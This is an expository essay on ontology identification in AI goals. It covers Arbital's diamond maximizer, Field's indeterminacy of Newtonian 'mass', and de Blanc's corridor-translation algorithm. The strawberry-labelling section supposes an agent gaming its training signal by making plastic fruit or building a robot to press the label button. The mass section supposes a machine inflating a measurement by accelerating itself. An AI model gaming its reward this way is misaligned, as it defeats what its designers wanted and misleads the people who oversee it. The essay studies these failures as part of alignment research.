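Even an agent that accepts the default rule has to decide what counts as carbon. Most carbon is carbon-12, whose nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds but is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The agent's original model had no neutrons, so its goal didn't specify whether carbon-14 counts.

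Even an agent that knows everything about carbon-14, including how it decays, still has to choose what to value when it rewrites its goal. It could count all nuclei with six protons as carbon, or only those that also have six neutrons. Both definitions cover almost all the carbon in ordinary diamonds, but only the first would give the agent a reason to make a diamond out of carbon-14.

Arbital's definition of diamond avoids the question by allowing any number of neutrons. But only someone who knew about neutrons could have added that clause, and a programmer in 1900 would have thought the definition complete without it.

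Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can sort everything into persons and things. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the parts humans have. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Even if scientists agree on all of this, it remains an open question whether a mind with these parts matters in the way a person does. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will answer that question, perhaps without noticing.

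The comparison is logically fair, but a cautious answer is riskier when the goal concerns persons. A diamond maximizer could restrict itself to carbon-12 and lose very little, because almost all carbon is carbon-12. Arbital suggests separating the easier task of rebinding the goal to at least carbon-12 from the task of judging edge cases. With persons, if an agent protects only the clear cases and chimpanzees do matter, its caution harms them.

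Edge cases also bear on strong orthogonality, the claim that wanting something for its own sake is no harder than working out how to get it. Suppose the aliens in Yudkowsky's thought experiment pay for diamonds instead of paperclips. A human who works for them has to find diamonds in the new physics, just as the diamond maximizer does. But the human can find out whether the aliens pay for diamonds made of carbon-14. The maximizer has no customer to ask, so it has to decide for itself whether those count, and skill at making diamonds won't settle the question. This is an extra step, though perhaps a small one, since the agent could toss a coin and be no less capable afterwards.

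The agent can't guarantee that another agent with the same original goal would decide the same way. Two diamond maximizers could start out identical except for the random numbers they use to break ties, learn the same physics, and then disagree about carbon-14. If later discoveries produced more edge cases, they could disagree about those too, without either having made an error.

### Models with several levels

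A realistic agent would model the world at several levels of detail, not only in terms of its smallest parts. In Arbital's example, it would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor, while knowing that the wings consist of atoms and the atoms contain nuclei. This might make rebinding easier. The agent could have a general concept of diamond as a hard, sparkling material, linked to a more detailed description based on carbon atoms. When it learned nuclear physics, it could keep the general concept and change the link.

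People do roughly this, but when the page was written, no one had proposed a formal way to do probability theory with models of this kind, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The approach would also leave open whether carbon-14 diamonds count, since they are hard and sparkling too.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls the move from atoms to subatomic particles a change of granularity, in which the model becomes more detailed but describes the same environment. Pärnpuu thinks such changes range from easy to extremely hard, and that they are only one part of the problem. The context can also change while the level of detail stays the same, as when an agent moves to a culture where pointing a finger is an insult. A method for finding carbon in a nuclear model wouldn't help with that, so there may be no single solution to ontology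 identification.

An agent's goal could stop matching its world model well before the agent discovered any new physics. Suppose it stores a one-carat diamond as a list of atoms, which would need about 10²² entries. It then finds a far more efficient method and records only "diamond crystal, 0.2 grams". Its beliefs about carbon, bonds and the diamond haven't changed. But its utility function counts type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours, and the new record lists no atoms, so the function returns zero, as if the diamond had gone. Arbital expects such changes to come much earlier than changes in fundamental physics, because a learning agent has reason to improve its representations all the time.

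This version of the problem is easier in one respect, because the old and new records describe the same atoms. There is therefore a correct way to convert one into the other, and the agent can check that the count is still correct. The conversion takes some extra programming but no new value judgement. If the agent can foresee that the change will disable its count, it also has a reason to write the conversion before the change.

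### Choosing a language for hypotheses

Arbital suggests a language for hypotheses that falls between AIXI's programs, which can have any internal structure, and AIXI-atomic's universes, which can have only one. This language could express any prediction, but its hypotheses would always have parts that a utility function can use. One simple candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, which consists of variables and arrows that show how each variable influences others over time. With such a network, a designer can at least refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond", which has no meaning in an arbitrary program.

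The hope is that in a rich enough language, the hypothesis that best explains the evidence will include diamond as a category. A program could then search that hypothesis for something that fits a given description. Arbital sketches a description of carbon as a thing made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The description doesn't use the words "electron", "proton" or "neutron", so the agent could repeat the search after every change to its model.

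The idea is promising but has two weaknesses. A network could always contain a simulation of a quite different program, which would hide the diamonds again. The search also needs an accurate description of its target. The description above requires six particles of each kind, so it matches carbon-12 but not carbon-14, which its author would have excluded without meaning to.

### Pointing at examples

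Programmers might show the agent examples instead of describing the goal. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* illustrates this with strawberries. The agent sees only pixels, but the teacher wants it to learn about the strawberry that caused them. If the agent learns this, a new theory of matter needn't affect its goal, because the strawberry is still there, whatever it turns out to be made of.

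A picture and its label have many causes. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry. The causes of a button press include the farm that grew the strawberry, the strawberry itself, the second person's belief about it and the force of a finger on the button. The teachers want the label to refer to the strawberry, but the examples don't show which of these causes it refers to.

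A clever enough learner will find that the later causes fit the examples better. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A theory about what presses the button explains that label, but a theory about strawberries doesn't. A convincing plastic strawberry also gets a positive label, which a theory about what the person believes can explain. An agent that learned to maximise such labels might make plastic fruit or build a robot to press the button. The fault might not show up early on, while the agent understands strawberries but not people.

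According to Arbital, this isn't hopeless. A learning algorithm might favour simple links between the object and the label, or rule out explanations that run through the person who gives the label. But a very capable learner might reintroduce such an explanation as some complicated property of the object that happens to predict what people will believe. A more exotic worry, which Arbital calls Christiano's hack, is that an agent able to model distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them was probably simulating it. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.

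### Asking the programmers

If an agent isn't sure what "diamond" means in its new model, it could ask its programmers. Arbital favors this over having the agent spread its efforts across all the possible meanings, especially when those meanings call for different plans. But the agent has to be able to identify its programmers, and its concept of a programmer may depend on the physics it has just given up. If its instructions define programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and it can find only quantum fields, it can't identify programmers or diamonds.

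A commenter on the page finds this unconvincing, arguing that no one would define a programmer in terms of atoms. An agent would learn what programmers are from experience, and the same learning process would work just as well under a new physical theory. The commenter thinks the problem is largely an artifact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write a definition directly into a model of the world even though everyone agrees that this would fail for realistic goals. The commenter says Bostrom independently raised the same objection. The commenter still accepts that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the real world.

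This is a strong reply to the story about the lost programmers. People didn't lose track of one another when they learned about quarks, and an agent that recognises programmers by their faces, voices and behaviour shouldn't lose track of them either. The reply is less helpful with the diamond maximizer's other difficulties. An agent that learns "diamond" from experience may learn "whatever makes people press the button", and one that learns it correctly will still have no answer to whether carbon-14 counts.

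Programmers could also check the agent's model themselves. Pärnpuu noted in 2016 that ontology identification wasn't yet a practical problem because people could still make adjustments by hand. Arbital also counts it among the problems designers are more likely to avoid in practice, as long as they can keep up with changes to the agent's model or some levels of the model stay the same. Today's programmers could answer a question about carbon-14 immediately because they know what neutrons are. If an agent asked about an edge case in a physics that no human had yet learned, the programmers would have to learn that physics before deciding whether they wanted what the agent described.

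## Newton's "mass" after Einstein: when an old word fits two new quantities

The diamond maximizer had one doubtful substance, carbon-14. A new theory of physics can also replace a quantity that every object has with two. Newton's mechanics contains a single quantity called mass, but Einstein's special relativity contains two that resemble it. A machine with the goal of maximising mass would have to decide which to maximise.

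One candidate is rest mass, m₀, the mass an observer finds when travelling alongside a body. The other is relativistic mass, M, which is the body's momentum divided by its velocity. If the body moves at speed v and light moves at speed c, then

M = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²).

Relativistic mass and rest mass are equal for a body at rest and almost equal at any speed Newton could have tested. The Earth orbits the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, the relativistic mass of a 1-kilogram body exceeds its rest mass by about five millionths of a gram. At 0.6 times the speed of light, the difference is a quarter of a kilogram.

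### Field's argument

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newton was talking about. Each quantity fits part of what Newtonians believed about mass, and nothing in their use of the word favours one part over the other.

| Newtonian belief about mass | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
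|---|---|---|
| It is the same for every observer | True | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False at high speed | True |
| The masses of colliding bodies add up to the same total before and after | False | True |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False at high speed | True only for a push at right angles to the motion |

The belief that collisions leave total mass unchanged fails for rest mass because kinetic energy can turn into rest mass. Suppose two 1-kilogram lumps collide head-on, each at 0.6 of the speed of light, and stick together. Their rest masses add up to 2 kilograms before the collision, but the combined lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. The total relativistic mass is 2.5 kilograms both before and after.

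Newton's definition of mass doesn't settle the question. As Lange quotes it in *Most Famous Equation*, mass is the quantity of matter, which arises from density and volume jointly. But density is mass per unit of volume, so "density" has the same two readings as "mass".

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, sets out the reasoning with an older term, "heavier than". Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, and people applied the term almost entirely to things on the Earth's surface, where the two go together. But an object on the Moon can have more mass and less weight than one on Earth, which leaves unclear whether it is "heavier" in those speakers' sense. If the term stood for nothing, nobody before Newton ever truly said that one thing was heavier than another. No third relation fits the term better than having more mass or having more weight.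 Field concludes that it "sort of stood for" both. Newton in effect discovered this ambiguity, and Einstein then discovered a similar one in Newton's own "more massive than".

Field calls this relation partial denotation. Newton's word "mass" partially denotes both rest mass and relativistic mass, and fully denotes neither. A Newtonian sentence about mass is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true because it holds on both readings. "A body's mass grows as it speeds up" has no truth value, because it is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass.

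### A machine that maximises mass

In a hypothetical example, engineers who know only Newton's physics build a machine whose goal is to make the mass of a 1-kilogram body as large as possible. The machine then learns relativity. It can either accelerate the body to 0.6 of the speed of light or leave it at rest and attach another 0.1 kilograms, but it doesn't have the resources to do both.

| Project | Rest mass (kg) | Relativistic mass (kg) |
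|---|---|---|
| Accelerate the body | 1 | 1.25 |
| Add matter | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The machine should add matter if "mass" means rest mass, and accelerate the body if it means relativistic mass. Newton would have seen no dilemma, since in his physics acceleration leaves mass unchanged. That belief seems to favour rest mass. But Newton also took momentum to be mass times velocity, and a machine that kept this second belief would put the moving body's mass at 1.25, its relativistic mass.

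The machine could compromise by weighting relativistic mass by w and rest mass by 1 − w. Acceleration then scores (1 − w)·1 + w·1.25, or 1 + 0.25w, and adding matter scores 1.1. The machine accelerates the body if w is above 0.4 and adds matter if it is below, but the original goal doesn't specify w.

Treating w as the probability that Newton's word meant relativistic mass makes sense on a view of vagueness associated with the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On that view, the question of what Newton's word meant has a correct answer, but nobody can discover it. Field finds this unbelievable, and thinks that a fact people can't discover is really different from the absence of any fact. If he is right, w is not the probability of anything. The machine can still use the number, but no evidence could show that 0.3 was a better value than 0.5.

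A more cautious machine might act only where the two readings agree. Here they disagree, so its rule doesn't determine which plan to choose. If it had enough resources for both projects, it could add matter and then accelerate the body, which would give a rest mass of 1.1 and a relativistic mass of 1.375. The rule would allow this plan because neither reading ranks any other plan higher.

Each reading also needs further decisions. Relativistic mass depends on the observer, so the machine could leave the body alone and accelerate itself to 0.6 of the speed of light. Measured from the machine, the body's relativistic mass would then be 1.25 kilograms. Ruling this out requires specifying whose measurements count, which was unnecessary in Newton's physics. The rest-mass reading requires choosing between the rest mass of a whole system and the sum of the rest masses of its parts. If the machine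 splits the body into two equal halves and sends them back and forth inside a box in opposite directions at 0.6 of the speed of light, the rest masses of the halves still add up to 1 kilogram, but the pair as a single system has a rest mass of 1.25 kilograms. In Newton's physics the two quantities are always equal, so there was no reason to distinguish them.

### The case for rest mass

John Earman and Arthur Fine's *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) rejected Field's claim that "mass" had no determinate referent. One argument for rest mass uses the four-dimensional form of relativity, which treats space and time together. In this form, a body's four-dimensional momentum is its rest mass times its four-dimensional velocity (p = m₀u). Rest mass then fits both the belief that momentum is mass times velocity and the belief that mass is the same for every observer, so relativistic mass loses its main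 advantage.

The argument has some force, because it comes from the mathematics of the better theory. But it identifies "mass" with rest mass by giving "velocity" a meaning Newton didn't have in mind. If velocity is still distance divided by time, relativistic mass is the quantity that satisfies the equation. So the choice of a meaning for "mass" now depends on which meaning we give "velocity". Even with the four-dimensional equation, the sum of the colliding bodies' rest masses can change in a collision.

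Physicists' preferences between rest mass and relativistic mass are limited evidence of what the machine's Newtonian designers wanted. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, quotes later advice from Einstein to speak only of rest mass, on the grounds that relativistic mass has no clear definition. Petkov also describes an "unprecedented campaign" against relativistic mass, which seems to have begun with a series of publications by the physicist L. B. Okun. Einstein's advice is a good reason for a machine to use rest mass in its calculations, but a designer who cared about how hard a moving body would hit a wall might prefer relativistic mass.

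### Samples and causes

Causal theories of reference, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, offer another way to find a single referent. On these theories, people can attach a word to a thing or substance through contact with it, and the word keeps referring to it even if most of their beliefs about it are false. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When people on Earth say "water", they mean the substance they have been in contact with, whatever it turns out to be made of.

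This seems promising for goals, because a machine whose goal concerned the stuff in its samples could change its theory without changing its target. But mass is a harder case than water, because Newtonians encountered it through balances, falling bodies and planets, where rest mass and relativistic mass are practically equal. Any causal link between one of these quantities and Newton's word also links the other to it.

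*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2010) describes a related difficulty, the "qua" problem. Someone who points at a cat and introduces the word "cat" might be naming cats, furry things or all living things, and needs a description to make clear which. Pointing is even less able to identify a theoretical quantity. Pointing at a hot oven doesn't pick out temperature unless the speaker adds some theory, and Einstein replaced the theory that Newtonians would have added for mass.

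Norton nevertheless thinks "mass" could have kept its referent. He compares identifying that referent to working out how many 5-gram coins are in a bag. If the coins together weigh 49 or 51 grams, there must be ten, because the bag can't contain a fraction of a coin. Similarly, if the world contains few quantities that "mass" could refer to, Newton's errors needn't prevent his word from referring to the right one. This is an effective answer to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that Newton's and Einstein's words have different physical referents because Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy. It is less effective against Field, because if the coins weighed 52.5 grams, exactly halfway between ten coins and eleven, ruling out fractional coins wouldn't determine which number was right.

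A machine could instead limit its goal to the conditions in which its old physics worked. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat proposes judging a theory's terms by whether their referents can be specified within the range where the theory is empirically accurate. Within that range, "mass" caused no trouble. A machine that adapted this proposal would score only slow-moving bodies, and would add matter because it could score no other project. This policy is workable, but the machine would be excluding fast-moving bodies by choice, without having discovered that speed adds no mass.

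### The more natural candidate

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) answers a much more radical argument by Putnam, that almost any theory comes out true if we are free to choose what its words refer to. Lewis replies that some things are more eligible than others to be referents, because their boundaries follow real differences in nature. We could treat the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and someone's left shoe as a single object, but it would be a poor candidate for the meaning of an ordinary word. Eligibility comes in degrees, and Lewis weighs it against how well a candidate fits what speakers say.

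Williams, in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how Lewis measures naturalness: a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of nature's most basic properties. If rest mass is basic, it needs no definition, while relativistic mass needs the formula with the square root. If energy, E, and momentum, p, are basic instead, relativistic mass is E/c², and rest mass is √(E² − p²c²)/c², which is longer. A machine that chose the shorter definition could therefore reach either answer, depending on which quantities its physics treats as basic. One could reasonably object that rest mass is more fundamental because all observers agree on it, but this adds a further test to length of definition.

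Lewis didn't think naturalness would settle this case. He cites Field's example as one in which two imperfect candidates are about equally good and the word refers to both. He calls this moderate indeterminacy and says nobody should deny it exists, but it may be uncommon. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientists' definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but that this doesn't normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. If so, many goals could survive a change of theory without becoming indeterminate as "mass" does.

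### What the word means and what the machine does

Suppose one of these replies succeeds and a philosopher proves that "mass" always meant rest mass, but the machine has already rewritten its goal in terms of relativistic mass. Observers would then have a reason to say that the machine has changed its goal. The proof would still give the machine no reason to stop accelerating the body, because its utility function assigns 1.25 to that project and 1.1 to the other, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the English word means.

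The proof would matter to a machine that looked for the correct reading of "mass" before rewriting its goal. Its designers could have told it to pursue whatever "mass" denotes according to a causal theory, or to pursue the most natural candidate. If such a rule gives a single answer, it could determine what the machine does. But the designers would have chosen that rule, and a machine with a different one could act differently without making any mistake about physics.

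Goals have this problem too, even though they are attitudes and not words. Lewis would have preferred to begin with attitudes, but he thought that doing so would only move the problem. Before the mass machine learned relativity, for example, it was disposed to choose whichever plan produced more mass, but it had only compared plans involving slow-moving bodies. Its choices therefore fit the same two readings as its vocabulary.

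The machine can't find the answer by checking that it still wants mass, either. Field discusses an objection by Steve Leeds, who accepts that the terms of earlier theories can be indeterminate but denies that our own can be. On this view, "'mass' refers to mass" nearly defines what it is for our own word to refer. Field replies that the sentence can be true even if "mass" is indeterminate, because "refers" is indeterminate in a matching way. Whichever quantity we take "mass" to mean, we also take "mass" to refer to that quantity. So a machine that asked itself "Am I still maximising mass?" would answer yes after either rewrite.

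### Faithful successors

A rewritten goal is a faithful successor if it ranks plans as the old goal did wherever the old physics was accurate. Maximising rest mass and maximising relativistic mass both pass this test, apart from differences too small for a Newtonian to measure. They rank plans differently only where the old physics was wrong, so an observer who knew everything about the original goal couldn't say that only one of them preserved it. If separate learners tend to form the same categories, they might all choose the same successor, but that choice would come from how they learn, not from the old goal.

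This is awkward for the claim that agents keep their starting goals, because it makes "the same goal" ambiguous. For strong orthogonality, it adds only a small extra decision, as in the carbon-14 case.

Pärnpuu calls a goal "warrantless" if it turns out to have no foundation, such as an instruction to find someone's sister when that person has no sister. Searching brings the agent no closer to achieving such a goal. The mass machine's goal, by contrast, has two faithful successors, and the machine can still make progress because both rank adding 0.1 kilograms above doing nothing. If it gave up on the grounds that Newton's "mass" doesn't exist, it would pass up a plan that is an improvement on either reading.

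## De Blanc's corridor: translating a goal by computation

The mass machine had two faithful successors to its old goal and no rule for choosing between them. In the paper that introduced ontological crises, de Blanc proposed an algorithm that could supply such a rule. It compares the structure of the old and new models, finds the map between them that distorts both as little as possible, and uses that map to translate the goal. He imagined that, before anyone switched the agent on, programmers would write a goal by hand for one simple model and the algorithm would translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. His worked example has just two models of a corridor, which turns out to be longer than the agent believed.

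### Finite state models

The method applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model enters a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The new state and the reading can both be partly random.

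Two kinds of matrix describe such a model. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j lists the probability that x leads from state j to each state. The sensor matrix A lists in column j the probability of each sensor reading in state j. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, can have different numbers of states, but de Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

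The map φ runs from new states to old ones. It is a matrix in which the entry φᵢⱼ is the share of new state j that corresponds to old state i. The shares in each column add up to 1. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by these shares:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ U₀(i)·φᵢⱼ.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a pairing. The last requirement matters most in practice, and de Blanc expects it to apply because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

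### Each model simulates the other

An isomorphism can be reversed, so de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it doesn't have to undo φ exactly. The two maps are good if each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict an action's effect in the new model by way of the old one, the algorithm translates the starting state with φ, applies the old transition matrix and translates the result back with φ⁻¹, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. Both conditions have counterparts in the other direction.

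De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true probability distribution and Q an approximation to it, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i)·ln[P(i)/Q(i)].

It is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The algorithm looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

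The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each term, which would require multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes.

### Four cells become five

The agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

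De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that lower the total. The search found several local optima, solutions that no small change can improve even though a better one may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
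| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal assigned a utility of 1 to cell 4 and 0 to the other cells. The only new cell that corresponds to old cell 4 is new cell 5, at the right end of the corridor, so the translated goal assigns 1 to that cell and 0 to the others. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer. He finds it marginally acceptable for the agent to stop one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

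The match is much looser in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from new cell 3 takes the agent to new cell 4. In the simulation, φ places the agent in old cell 2 with a probability of 0.503, and moving right then takes it to old cell 3. The published φ⁻¹ translates old cell 3 into new cell 4 with a probability of 0.715, so the simulation gives the correct result a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the two ends, but the probability of recovering new cell 3 is only 0.276.

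### Goals about the middle

De Blanc tests only the goal of standing at the right end, but his matrix also translates other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No cell in the longer corridor is both. The translated goal gives a utility of 0.496 to new cell 3, which is two steps from the left end, and 1 to new cell 4, which is one step from the right end.

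The change would affect what the agent does. It has no action for standing still in the middle of the corridor, so in the old model it could spend at most half its time in cell 3, and it didn't matter whether it stepped out left or right. In the new model, the agent has a reason to prefer one side, because going back and forth between cells 3 and 4 gives an average utility of 0.748, while going back and forth between cells 4 and 5 gives 0.5.

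The matrices show why the goal of standing at the right end translated better. Suppose a goal depends only on what the agent's sensors would show, so that U₀ = vA₀, where v lists the value of each reading. Its translation is vA₀φ. Because the algorithm makes A₀φ close to A₁, the translation is close to vA₁, which is the same goal in the new model. "Stand at the right end" is a goal of this kind, and so is "stay away from both ends".

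This makes the corridor an easy test. De Blanc devised his method to avoid defining goals by the agent's inputs, but a designer could have defined this goal that way, as seeing the right-hand wall. A goal about old cell 3 does need the translation, because cells 2 and 3 look the same to the agent, and his method changes that goal.

The result is mixed evidence for strong orthogonality. The algorithm finds φ without using the utility function, so the search takes the same amount of computation whatever the agent's goal is. But the translation preserves some goals and changes others, so an agent that insisted on keeping its goal exactly would find some goals harder to keep than others. How hard a goal is to keep depends on how closely it is tied to distinctive observations, and benevolent goals have no special advantage.

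### Where the algorithm falls short

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. A model with only 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. He also leaves open how to handle changes to the agent's sensors or motors, models that use time steps of different lengths, and continuous models.

Because the search can stop at different local optima, two identical agents could settle on different maps and end up with different goals, like the two diamond maximizers that broke ties differently. More runs would make this less likely, but wouldn't help if several maps were equally good. For example, an agent might model its world as a ring of four cells that all look the same, in which it can step clockwise or anticlockwise. If it replaces this model with an exact copy, there are four perfect maps,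 one for each rotation of the ring. A goal of standing in cell 2 could then become a goal of standing in any of the four cells, even though the agent has learned nothing. Also requiring φ to preserve the agent's beliefs about its current position would solve this case, provided the agent had some idea of where it was.

Another difficulty arises when the new model is more detailed. Suppose a robot on a ten-metre track records its position in whole metres and wants the number to be as high as possible. It then gets a model that records centimetres. If φ assigns each centimetre to the metre that contains it, every position in the last metre has the same utility, and the robot has no reason to continue to the end. A φ that split each position between neighbouring metres could give a smoother goal. But de Blanc's criterion selects φ only for good predictions, so it would produce a smoother goal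 only by chance.

The algorithm also ignores how the agent came to adopt its new model. A new theory often explains how parts of the old one map onto it. Special relativity, for instance, explains why Newton's formulas work at low speeds, so an agent that had followed the argument wouldn't need to reconstruct that mapping from two sets of matrices.

### Why this distance?

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader thought the choice of ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, since he doesn't explain the choice. This reader worried that the divergence isn't symmetrical, since D(P‖Q) usually differs from D(Q‖P), and that an agent using it might behave erratically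 when it changed models.

The asymmetry is less of a problem than it might seem, because De Blanc's total includes the simulation of each model by the other. Exchanging the old and new models, along with φ and φ⁻¹, therefore leaves the total unchanged. But the choice of measure still affects the translated goal, as a variation on his example shows. In this variation, φ⁻¹ stays as published, a share s of new cell 3 goes to old cell 3, and the rest goes to old cell 2. The simulation then gives the correct result a probability of 0.715s when the agent moves left from new cell 3, and 0.715(1 − s) when it moves right.

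If the designer instead adds up the probabilities of wrong predictions, every value of s is equally good. The two probabilities of a correct prediction sum to 0.715 whatever s is, and the same cancellation occurs when the new model simulates the old one. For the agent that wanted old cell 3, the utility of new cell 3 is s, so this measure allows any utility from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence puts s close to a half because it takes logarithms, and its penalty would be infinite if s were 0 or 1. The published utility of 0.496 therefore comes largely from how de Blanc chose to penalise errors, and no fact about the corridor makes that choice correct.

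Jessica Taylor makes the general objection. Ideally, the new model would only add detail to the old one, so that a map between them could preserve all of the old structure (a homomorphism). Taylor points out that physics hasn't developed this way, and that fitting relativity to Newtonian mechanics requires some warping. One could measure the warping and minimise it, but Taylor sees no reason to think any particular measure is right. Choosing a measure looks more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

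Even the corridor can't be translated without some warping, because no exact map exists between the old model and the new one. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives two conditions for a homomorphism between decision problems: actions must have matching effects and earn matching rewards. Suppose we require matching sensor readings instead of matching rewards. The left ends must correspond, because their sensor readings match. One step to the right leads to cell 2 in both models, so the second cells correspond, and by the same reasoning so do the third and fourth. But old cell 4 is the right end of its corridor and new cell 4 isn't, so their sensor readings differ.

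Some translations are not arbitrary even when there is no exact map. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) shows that a simplified model can satisfy the paper's conditions for use in planning even where no homomorphism or bisimulation connects it to the detailed one. In the corridor, the share s had no effect on the goal of standing at the right end. Taylor's objection is most serious for goals on which reasonable measures give different results, such as standing in old cell 3. An agent with such a goal needs a preference about how to translate it, and the old goal doesn't contain one.

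### Distances that include rewards

More recent work offers distances with better mathematical properties. A bisimulation metric, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, treats two states as similar if they offer similar immediate rewards and lead to similar next states. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to states in two different models. For action a in state s of one model and action a′ in state s′ of the other, the difference is

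|R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a′)| + γ·W(P₁, P₂).

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards, and γ is again a discount factor. P₁ and P₂ are the probability distributions over next states, and W is the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between s and s′ is the largest difference between any action and its closest counterpart.

Tao and colleagues prove that this distance is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality, so the distance from a first model to a third is at most the sum of the two steps between them. Kullback–Leibler divergence has neither property. They also bound the reward an agent loses by reusing an old plan. If the plan was optimal in the old model and the agent matches states and actions well, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its old counterpart. With γ = 0.9 and a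 largest distance of 0.1, the agent loses at most 2 units of discounted reward.

An agent in an ontological crisis can't use this result directly, because the formula requires rewards in both models and the agent has them only in the old one. It could use a map to copy the old rewards into the new model, and look for the map that gives the smallest distances, but this can fail badly. Suppose the old model includes a state in which the machine is permanently broken and earns nothing. A map that matches every new state to the broken one gives every new state a reward of zero. All the distances are then zero, and the old plan is guaranteed to lose nothing, because no action matters any more. De Blanc's sensor terms would normally prevent such a map, since a working machine and a broken one give different readings.

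These metrics also build in a value choice. According to *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), the calculation starts from a "ground cost" between states, which in reinforcement learning is the difference in their rewards. That is sensible for a designer who already knows what matters in both models, but the agent here is still trying to find that out.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows how to calculate bisimulation metrics with an algorithm for planning under uncertain probabilities. In tests, this was more efficient than the standard method. A faster calculation would help an agent compare candidate maps, but the agent would still have to search for them.

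### Goals that don't need a map

A designer might instead look for concepts that are certain to have a counterpart in the new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They give conditions that guarantee one agent's variable is a function of the other's, and the guarantee still holds if there are small errors in those conditions. But the two corridor models predict that an agent starting from the left end will see the right-hand wall after different numbers of steps, three in one model and four in the other. An agent that changes models because the old one predicted badly could therefore apply the theorem only to situations in which the old model predicted well.

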